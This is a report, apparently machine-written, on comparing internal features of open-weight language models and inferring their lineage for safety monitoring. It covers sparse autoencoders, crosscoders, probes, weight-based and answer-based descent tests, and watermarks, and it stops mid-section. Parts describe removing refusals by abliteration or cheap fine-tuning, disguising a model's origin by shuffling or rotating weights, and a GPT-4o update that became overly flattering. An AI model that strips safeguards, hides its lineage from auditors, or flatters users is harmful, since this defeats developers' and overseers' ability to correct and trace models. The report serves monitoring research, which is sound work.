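# Comparing the internal features of open-weight AI models from different developers, and its use for safety monitoring

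## Open-weight models, internal features and what it means to compare them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Most are not strictly open source, because their developers publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. It also explained that open-weight models are hard to supervise because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, users can remove safeguards by training the model further, and it is difficult to monitor what people do with their copies.

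Anyone with a model's weights can also run it and record every number it computes on the way to an answer, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Researchers have started to compare models using these numbers, looking for concepts or tendencies that one model represents internally and another does not. This method, called model diffing, could be useful for safety because it might reveal a behaviour in a new model that nobody had thought to test for.

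### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training, and most of the models discussed here have billions of them. The weights determine how the model predicts the next token in a sequence. To write a paragraph, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

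Most of these models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes that vector through a stack of layers, 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between the vectors of different tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total as the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the output of all the layers so far. The vector may have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

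An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Unlike weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, activations change with every token, so they show how the model processes a particular text.

Comparing the activations of two models entry by entry does not work. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that connects to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The 500th number in an activation therefore has no fixed meaning. There is no reason to expect it to correspond to the 500th number in another developer's model, so a comparison needs some other unit.

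### Concepts as directions

The usual unit is a direction. An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and according to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in that space. How far the activation extends along the direction gives the strength of the concept. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". When several concepts are present, the activation is the weighted sum of their directions. The concepts can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, because only the step from concepts to activation has to be linear.

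A feature here is a direction that represents a recognisable concept or behaviour. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model made by Anthropic. They listed features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code, and reported that such features respond to the same thing in several languages and in images.

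A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but a model that writes code and discusses immunology in several languages presumably needs more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents concepts as directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so it can fit in more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were active most of the time, but it stored more of them, no longer all at right angles, when they were rarely active.

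Overlapping features interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a simple nonlinear step that sets small or negative values to zero can remove much of the noise. "Toy Models of Superposition" states that it is very unclear how far results from toy networks carry over to real ones.

The next year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a single neuron in a real, though tiny, language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is expected under superposition but does not prove it, because the same researchers also found neurons that responded to unrelated things in networks they had trained to have no superposition. Whatever the cause, individual neurons are poor units for comparing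 models.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites one model's activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers train it separately and leave the model itself unchanged. In the formulation of Bricken and colleagues, it approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant offset, each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength on the token in question. The encoder computes the strengths from x, and the decoder adds the directions back up.

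An example with two dimensions and three features shows the steps. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for French text, (−0.5, 0.87) for computer code and (−0.5, −0.87) for medical advice, which puts them 120 degrees apart. The offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder. A French sentence produces the activation (2, 0). The encoder multiplies this by each direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives 2 for French, −1 for code and −1 for medicine. It then sets negative values to zero. Only French remains, at strength 2, so the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which reconstructs the activation perfectly even though the directions overlap.

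A French comment inside a program might have French at strength 2 and code at strength 1. Its activation is then (2, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder's products are 1.5 for French, about 0 for code and about −1.5 for medicine. The autoencoder therefore detects French at 1.5 instead of 2 and misses code, and its reconstruction, (1.5, 0), is off by 0.87. Interference between the overlapping directions causes these errors. With thousands of dimensions the directions overlap far less, but a trained autoencoder still leaves part of every activation unexplained.

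In practice nobody supplies the directions. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts encoder and decoder together to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = (reconstruction error)² + α × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term penalises explanations that use many features, and α sets how severely. The penalty is needed because setting negative values to zero would still leave many small positive ones, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token, a rule called TopK. Even for a tiny model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations and dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features.

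This process produces each feature as a numbered direction without a name. Researchers name it by collecting the inputs on which it is strongest, or by changing its strength and observing the effect, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. Another language model often writes the label. A plausible label doesn't establish that the feature reflects something the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which autoencoders were trained on a transformer that had random weights and had learned nothing, yet still produced features with plausible automatic explanations.

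### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that detects one chosen property, such as deception or misuse, from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher might collect activations from a thousand requests for help with malware and a thousand harmless programming requests, for example, then fit a list of weights w and an offset c so that w·x + c is positive when the activation x comes from a malware request and negative otherwise. Running the fitted probe adds very little computation, because the model computes x anyway. A probe is trained to detect only the property its builder chose, and it may instead learn an incidental difference in wording between the two sets of labelled examples. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activation, not whether the model uses it.

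Steering tests whether a feature affects behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, or subtracts it, and the remaining layers continue from the altered vector. When Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge. If suppressing a suspected censorship feature consistently makes answers less censored, that is causal evidence, which a label cannot provide. But strong steering can also produce activations that would not occur with ordinary text, so suppression that removes an existing behaviour is better evidence than amplification that produces a new one.

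### What a comparison is for

Developers mostly assess new models with behavioural tests, which look only at inputs and outputs. People write those tests, so the tests cover risks that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives this limitation as the main reason to compare models' internals, and draws an analogy with software. A programmer who approves an update runs a "diff" tool, which lists the changed lines, instead of rereading a million lines of code. Model diffing would similarly show how a new model differs internally from a reference model, which has already been examined. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

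In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model overly flattering. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that comparing the update with the previous version could have flagged the change before release, though they did not run that comparison. Their experiments used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once so that both share a dictionary of features. One such comparison can flag thousands of features for people to examine, and according to Anthropic, perhaps only a small fraction of them correspond to meaningful risks.

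The analogy fails because features, unlike lines of code, are estimates from a training process with a random start. Two people who run a diff tool on the same files get the same list, but two autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones). On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and after nine runs about 35% of the features in a given run had still appeared in no other. Many of these unmatched features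 had clear, convincing explanations. A careless comparison could therefore report a difference between two models that comes only from differences between autoencoder training runs.

Later work suggests that this problem is less serious, though it does not remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose, who had already found more agreement when the model and dictionary were small, as they were here. In the GPT-2 runs, most features recurred nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. Removing the unstable group barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation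 space in each run, which suggests that each autoencoder had divided that region differently.

Unstable features may still matter for safety. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and a behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions might well depend on a rare feature. A small effect on average prediction does not show that a feature is harmless to lose. Training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that recur would guard against false differences, but it multiplies the compute needed and may discard these rare features.

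### Three monitoring jobs

"Monitoring" covers three different jobs here, and a method that suits one may be useless for another.

Screening a release means examining a new model for behaviour that the reference model lacks, ideally before publication because release is irreversible. A developer can screen its own model or give auditors early access, while everyone else has to wait until it is published. Screening happens once per model, so it can be slow and expensive, and false alarms are tolerable. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an audit should accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

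Tracking derivatives means following what people make from a model after its release. They fine-tune it on new data, merge it with other models, or quantise it (store the weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware). A derivative usually keeps its parent's architecture, which makes comparison easier, and the parent is the natural reference model. The aim is to find out what the modification changed, in particular whether it removed a safeguard. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take down models modified for harmful purposes, although copies may survive elsewhere. A check has to use little enough computation to be repeated across many uploads.

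Monitoring a model in use means checking its activations while it answers real requests, usually with a probe or by tracking a few known features. False alarms matter a great deal here because a detector that wrongly flags one request in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles a million requests daily. Only whoever runs the model has access to its activations, so a company that serves an open-weight model can monitor it this way, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine without the owner's cooperation. Even where access is no obstacle, Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that interpretability techniques had seen little use in production systems.

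## Which models exist and what they are descended from

Anyone who wants to screen open-weight models by comparing them must first list them and work out which ones derive from which. The usual starting point is the Hugging Face Hub, a website where developers publish weights for others to download. In late October 2026, its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. Each repository on the site is a folder of files that usually holds one model or one version of a model. According to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August, or by roughly 2,500 a day.

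Most of these models have few users. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000) account for 99.2% of all downloads. Curated lists are shorter. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* covers 817 notable models from 270 organisations, and Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 "mainline" models, which other people build on. These lists are useful for finding reference models but much less useful for finding dangerous derivatives, because a model modified for a harmful purpose can do damage with very few downloads.

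### Who makes the models people build on

Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common ancestor. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026 that counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the Hub, or about 5% of all repositories, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen's figure was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. People were adding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

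Alibaba itself claimed about twice as many derivatives, more than 300,000 from over 460 Qwen models, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. There is therefore no agreed number even for the most popular family. The difference may come from what each side counts. An earlier Hugging Face analysis, described in Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, found more than 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base but more than 200,000 repositories tagged with its name. If Alibaba counted by name, that would account for much of the gap.

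Download figures indicate which models developers rely on, but not how many people use them. Diario TI explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one person or one automated build process can generate many downloads. Rai gives more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen over six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The sources agree on the broader trend. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads at 41% over the past year.

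Many more organisations released open models in 2025, but people kept building on models from the same few. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that derivatives with more than five downloads were increasingly based on Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek models. This helps with monitoring, because a small set of well-examined reference models would cover a large share of the derivatives that people use. The same concentration also means that a flaw in one base model can reach thousands of others. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such flaws could cause many applications to fail together. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

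The version of a model that people run may not be the one its developer released. In the October copy of Hugging Face's list of trending models, DeepSeek's newest release, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, had 117,000 downloads, while a quantised version from a research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria had 1.38 million. Another user had already published a version with its refusals removed, which had 27,100 downloads. The Hub listed the original at 763 billion parameters, the quantised version at 197 billion and the version without refusals at 748 billion, so a reader could not tell from the listed sizes that all three are versions of the same model.

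### How the models differ, and which differences matter

The internals of two models are easiest to compare when the models have the same design. Models from different developers usually have different designs, as in these three examples, with figures from the developers' published specifications.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Layers | Entries in an activation | Tokens in vocabulary |
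|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion | 5 billion | 36 | 2,880 | about 201,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 61 | 7,168 | about 129,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 | 4,096 | about 152,000 |

The two larger models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole feedforward part of each layer. A mixture of experts splits most of that part into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b it picks 4 out of 128, so the model uses only 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. Many large open releases in 2026 have the same design, including Tencent's Hy3, which has 299 billion parameters according to the *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026).

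The models also differ in how they handle attention. Half of the layers in gpt-oss attend only to a short window of recent tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 compresses what it stores about earlier tokens to save memory. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, has introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of storing data for each one. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba, another mechanism that keeps a running summary.

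Models with these differences can still be compared, because attention and feedforward layers of every kind add their output to the residual stream, which researchers can record in all of these models. Experts complicate comparison mainly when a researcher wants to study their internal computations, since each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it.

Activation size is a more basic obstacle. Each activation vector has 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-120b and 7,168 in DeepSeek-R1, so a researcher can't subtract one from the other. The models also differ in depth. Layer 30 is near the end of gpt-oss-120b but halfway through DeepSeek-R1. A researcher has to choose which layers to pair, and a bad choice could make two similar models look different.

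Models can use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Each activation belongs to a token, so comparing two models' activations on the same text requires matching their tokens. For example, one model might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", while another splits it into "unbeliev" and "able". Their activations can be compared at the end of the word, but the first model's "un" has no counterpart in the second. Chat models also use different markers to show where a user's message starts and ends, and some behaviours may depend on those markers.

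A few models are exceptions to this pattern, such as LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Each position therefore has a different activation on each pass, and none of these corresponds neatly to the single activation the position would have in an ordinary model.

Most derivatives keep their parent's design, so they raise none of these problems. Whether two models are related therefore affects both how hard they are to compare and how to interpret the result.

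### Why nobody can watch a model centrally after its release

People use a closed model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the company's servers. The company can record requests, check who its customers are, close abusive accounts and replace the model when something goes wrong. OpenAI replaced a model in 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that case with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads when the paper was written. If a serious flaw were found in gpt-oss, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not delete anyone's copy or make anyone install the correction.

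No one has a full record of how people use an open-weight model, either. Some people use it through hosting companies, which can keep logs, but each company sees only its own traffic. Others run it on their own machines, where no outsider can see what they do. A person could ask one host for part of a dangerous procedure, ask another for the next part and finish at home, and no single log would contain the whole procedure. Tse and colleagues point out that developers therefore can't detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular harm to whoever caused it. They suggest using indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable closed models, which may resemble what people do with open ones, but they acknowledge that these signals don't fully make up for the missing records.

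Safeguards don't solve the problem either, because whoever holds the weights can remove them. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach it, and a user who runs the model privately can leave the filter out. Others are part of the model, usually because the developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo this training. Abliteration removes refusals without fine-tuning. It finds the direction in activation space that the model uses for refusal and edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent it. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 models on the Hub by searching for "abliterated".

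Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive such changes, with limited success. According to Casper and colleagues, the designers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even if a defence survived thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars to overcome it. People who fine-tune a model on harmless data also sometimes weaken its refusals by accident, and they have no reason to check whether they have done so.

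Developers have the most control over a model before release, and Z.AI used some of that control by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, and that Z.AI then opened access through an API and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI staff co-wrote this account, which does not give the results of the evaluations. The weights came out on 4 September 2026, and an early count in the Artifacts Hub recorded 410,100 downloads. The staged release gave evaluators time to find problems, but it could not address any they missed.

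After release, outsiders can still examine the weights and any derivatives that people publish. They can do this without the cooperation of the people who use the model, and without relying on the developer's account of its own work, which is often short on detail.

### What developers report about safety

Casper and colleagues checked how much developers write about safeguards that are especially important for open-weight models. In October 2025, they identified the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a foundation model that year. They selected the most popular model family from each, then read the technical reports and model cards that developers publish to describe their models.

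The documentation for six of the ten model families mentioned curating training data for safety. IBM (Granite-3.3) wrote a section about it, OpenAI (gpt-oss), NVIDIA (Nemotron-Nano) and Microsoft (Phi-4) each wrote a paragraph, and Alibaba (Qwen3) and Google (Gemma 3) each wrote one to three sentences. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5 did not mention it. Data curation matters because a capability that the model never learned is hard to restore, whereas refusal training leaves the capability in place. However, some of the descriptions concern later stages of training, where filtering probably does less to resist tampering.

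Only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation, a test of what a model can do after someone has deliberately modified it. It fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful purposes before release and published the results in a separate paper. For the other nine families, the published information covered how the original model behaved but not how dangerous a modified copy might be. None of the ten families' developers reported training to resist tampering, a staged release, or any provenance method that would help people recognise the model or its descendants.

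The survey measured only what developers disclosed, so a developer may have done work that it didn't describe. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA publish separate filtering models, which the survey excluded because users can remove them. The survey is also a year old. The documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned no staged release, but GLM-5.3 had one, so practice has changed in at least one case. Still, if developers have not marked their models, outsiders must examine the models themselves to infer their descent.

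### Declared and inferred descent

Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can name its parent model and say whether the new one is a fine-tune, a merge or a quantised copy. These declarations are the easiest evidence of lineage to collect, but an uploader can omit the parent or name the wrong one, and someone who has broken a licence or removed a safeguard may have a reason to hide it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) combined Hugging Face's download history since June 2020 with a derivation tree that relied partly on manual annotation.

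Researchers have therefore looked for signs of descent in the models. When a developer fine-tunes a model, each weight starts at its value in the parent and usually changes only slightly, so the two models' weights remain similar. Models that started from different random weights lack this similarity, even if they behave alike.

Horwitz and colleagues reconstructed models' family trees from weights alone. Their method must establish which models are related and which came first. Suppose two companies separately fine-tune a base model B, producing A and C. If each moves the weights by a distance of 1, in unrelated directions, then A and C are about 1.4 apart. The shortest links correctly join A to B and B to C. But the distances could be exactly the same if someone had fine-tuned A to make B, then B to make C, so distances alone don't show which model came first.

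Horwitz and colleagues inferred the direction of descent from the finding that certain properties of the weight distribution, such as the number of extreme values, change steadily during training. They combined this evidence with the distances between models' weights and searched for the tree that best fitted both. The method recovered the structure of real families, including Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. It needs the full weights of every model, and it works best when the models share an architecture, because otherwise there is no simple distance between their weights.

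This kind of family tree can't fully represent merged models because it allows each model only one parent. If someone averages the weights of A and C, the method would have to attach the merge to one of them and omit the other as a parent. Casper and colleagues list mixed descent as an unsolved problem, along with estimating how much each parent contributed. This matters for safety because a merge could inherit a harmful behaviour from the omitted parent.

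### Testing whether two models are related

Sometimes an investigator only suspects that one particular model derives from another, and doesn't need the whole family tree. Zhu and colleagues developed tests for this case. The hidden units in a feedforward layer start with random weights, so their order is arbitrary. In two separately trained models, unit 7 of one should resemble unit 7 of the other no more than it resembles any other unit in that model. Fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units, so same-numbered units in a parent and its derivative still match.

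The test gives the two models a similarity score, then shuffles the units of one model many times and recalculates the score each time. If n is the number of shuffles and k is the number that score at least as high as the original order, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

This p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the models were independent. If none of 999 shuffles scores as high as the original, p is 0.001. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

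Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the units before publishing and rearranging the connected weights to match. The model then behaves exactly as before. Rotating the residual stream would hide the origin in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to withstand such disguises. In many current transformers, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, which it computes with separate sets of weights. The test runs both models on the same text and pairs up their units twice, once using each of these numbers. The two pairings should largely agree if the models are related, whatever order the units are in, but have no reason to agree otherwise. Rotating the residual stream doesn't hide the relationship, because the hidden units still compute the same values.

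This version's output is no longer an exact probability, although it behaved much like one in the experiments. The test can also locate inherited parts in a model of a different size. For example, Meta made Llama 3.2 3B partly by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test could identify which parts Meta had kept. For designs that lack the paired numbers, an investigator has to build a substitute model first. This is one reason Casper and colleagues still call for methods that work on any architecture.

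Distillation is harder to detect with any test that relies on weights. A developer distils a model, the teacher, by training another model, the student, on text the teacher has generated. The student can pick up the teacher's style, reasoning habits and perhaps its faults, but its weights derive from its own starting weights. Comparing the two models' weights would correctly show no descent from the teacher, but would not detect the teacher's influence at all.

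### Tests that need only a model's answers

An investigator may suspect that a company is serving a derivative of an open-weight model but be unable to inspect its weights. Nikolic and colleagues developed a test that needs only inputs and outputs. The investigator gives the suspected derivative and its alleged parent many prompts and measures how often they continue with the same token, then compares this rate with how often the suspect agrees with models known to be unrelated. For example, agreement with the alleged parent on 70% of prompts and with unrelated models on 40% to 50% would suggest descent.

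On more than 600 models, between 90% and 95% of the relationships that the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, so the results don't establish how well the test works on models a hundred times larger. A model that has learned to imitate another will also agree with it more often, so a high score could reflect either copied weights or copied answers, and a regulator or licence holder may need to know which.

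Kuditipudi and colleagues found more specific evidence of descent in the order of a model's training data. Language models tend to remember text from late in training somewhat better than text from early in training. If a developer shuffled its training data at random, the probabilities an independent model assigns to the examples should be unrelated to their order. The test measures the probability the suspected descendant assigns to each training example and checks whether these probabilities rise with the example's place in the order.

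Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. In all but six cases, the probability of such a correlation by chance was at most about one in 100 million. Casper and colleagues think the approach might help with comparisons across architectures. However, the test requires the parent model's training data in its original order, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish their data. Alibaba could in principle use the test to prove that someone had built on Qwen, but an outside auditor could not. The test also requires the probabilities that the suspected descendant assigns to particular text. Many commercial services don't provide these directly, and estimating them from the model's answers alone takes many more queries.

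Casper and colleagues consider deliberate concealment an open problem for lineage inference. The second test by Zhu and colleagues withstands the rearrangements described above, but someone hiding a model's origin can retrain, merge and prune it in sequence, and nobody has shown that any test survives every such combination. A negative result therefore can't prove that a model is independent. Checking a new upload against every model on the Hub would take about 3 million comparisons, so an investigator would normally start with a short list of likely parents.

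### Watermarks

Lineage would be easier to establish if developers marked their models in advance. Some watermarks bias a model's choice of words as it writes, creating a pattern that a detector can recognise. These are useful for closed models, but users of open-weight models can switch them off because the code that applies them is separate from the weights.

Other watermarks are part of the weights. A developer can train a model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on suspected derivatives without access to their weights. The developer can instead add a faint pattern of noise across the weights and look for it later. This requires access to the suspected derivative's weights but leaves no odd behaviour for anyone to discover. In either case, only someone who knows the secret can check for the mark, and publishing the secret would help people remove it.

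Durability is the main problem. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and pruning made watermarks in text generated by open-weight models undetectable. These are ordinary modifications that people make for convenience, not to hide anything. Some of the noise patterns survive deliberate attempts to remove them, but they remain vulnerable to distillation and to combinations of modifications. Researchers have no standard benchmark for such combinations, so claims about different watermarks are hard to compare.

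A watermark also can't help with models that developers have already released without one. For a new model, it would mainly support a developer's claim that a derivative came from that model. A missing mark would be weak evidence about a model's origin, since the uploader might have removed the mark or started from an unmarked model.

Cryptographic proof of training would be stronger. It would let a developer prove that a model came from a particular training process, such as one that excluded certain data, without revealing the data. At present this takes far too much computation for models with billions of parameters, and Casper and colleagues expect only niche uses even if it comes to need less.

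### A model with two developers' names

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B shows why descent matters when comparing models. DeepSeek published it in May 2025 under its own account, so someone sorting models by publisher would file it under DeepSeek. Its name refers to both DeepSeek-R1-0528, the 671-billion-parameter model in the table above, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

DeepSeek's model card describes a different origin. DeepSeek started with Qwen3-8B-Base, which Alibaba had trained to predict text but had not yet turned into an assistant, and trained it further on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1-0528. The weights descend from Alibaba's model, and DeepSeek's large model influenced them through distillation. According to the card, the architecture is identical to Qwen3-8B's, but the tokeniser settings differ, so DeepSeek tells users in the card to take the configuration files from its own repository.

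Alibaba made Qwen3-8B from the same base model with its own further training. The two are therefore siblings, and neither is the parent of the other. If W stands for the weights of the base model, then

Qwen3-8B = W + (Alibaba's changes)

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B = W + (DeepSeek's changes)

Both models started with everything that Alibaba's initial training put into W. This includes most of their information about language and the world, and possibly any slant in the original training text. Later training can modify what W contained.

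A weight-based method should place the model in the Qwen family without using the model card. It would miss the link to DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose 61 layers and much wider activations have no direct counterpart in a model with 36 layers. A test based on answers might detect a resemblance to both Qwen and DeepSeek-R1-0528, but it would not by itself show that the weights came from Qwen and the reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1-0528. In this case, the developer disclosed both sources on the card.

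If an auditor found a feature for political censorship in both 8B models, both may have inherited it from Qwen3-8B-Base, so the finding would not show that two developers had built it in independently. The auditor could check by looking for the feature in the base model. If it was there, the finding would count as one case, from Alibaba's initial training. If not, both companies might have added it later, or the two rounds of later training might have drawn on similar text.

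The choice of reference model also depends on what the auditor wants to learn. Subtracting Qwen3-8B from DeepSeek's version would cancel what the two models share (W) but leave Alibaba's changes mixed with DeepSeek's. A refusal that DeepSeek seems to have removed might then be one that Alibaba added and DeepSeek's model never had. Comparing DeepSeek's model with Qwen3-8B-Base instead would isolate what DeepSeek changed.

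## Whether features in different models can be matched

Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B started from the same base weights, so a direction that represents refusal in one probably represents something similar in the other. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 started from different random weights, and their activations differ in size. Comparing their features makes sense only if separate training runs tend to produce similar internals.

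Two models can be similar in three ways. They may have a similar overall geometry, meaning they place the same texts close together or far apart. Their individual features may correspond, so that each has its own direction for immunology, for example. Or a tool built on one model, such as a probe for deception, may work on the other after a conversion. Each kind of similarity needs its own evidence, because two models could arrange most texts the same way and still differ in a feature that matters for safety.

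### Measuring overall geometry

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a common measure of overall geometry. Researchers run the same m texts through both models, keep one activation per text, and subtract each model's average activation. For model A, they then fill in a table K with m rows and m columns. The entry in row i and column j is the product of A's activations for texts i and j (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). A second table, L, holds the same products for model B. In the linear version that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use in *From Plato to Aristotle*,

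CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Both tables have m rows and m columns whatever the size of the activations, so CKA can compare models whose activations differ in size. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change its table, so their arbitrary orientation doesn't matter either.

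A high CKA score is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. Suppose model A represents three texts as (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so text 1 is the odd one out. Model B represents them as (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 0), so text 3 is. The models pair different texts, yet their CKA is 28/40, or 0.7. Shuffling B's three activations into all six orders gives an average CKA of 0.8, so 0.7 is below the chance average. Real studies use many more texts, but their activations also have many more entries, so chance scores can still be high.

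### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave vision models images and language models the matching captions, and found that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

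*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the analysis with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. It identified two reasons larger models would score higher even without any real similarity. The CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of entries in an activation relative to the number of texts, as in the three-text example. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck.

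Their correction is to shuffle the texts of one model many times and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

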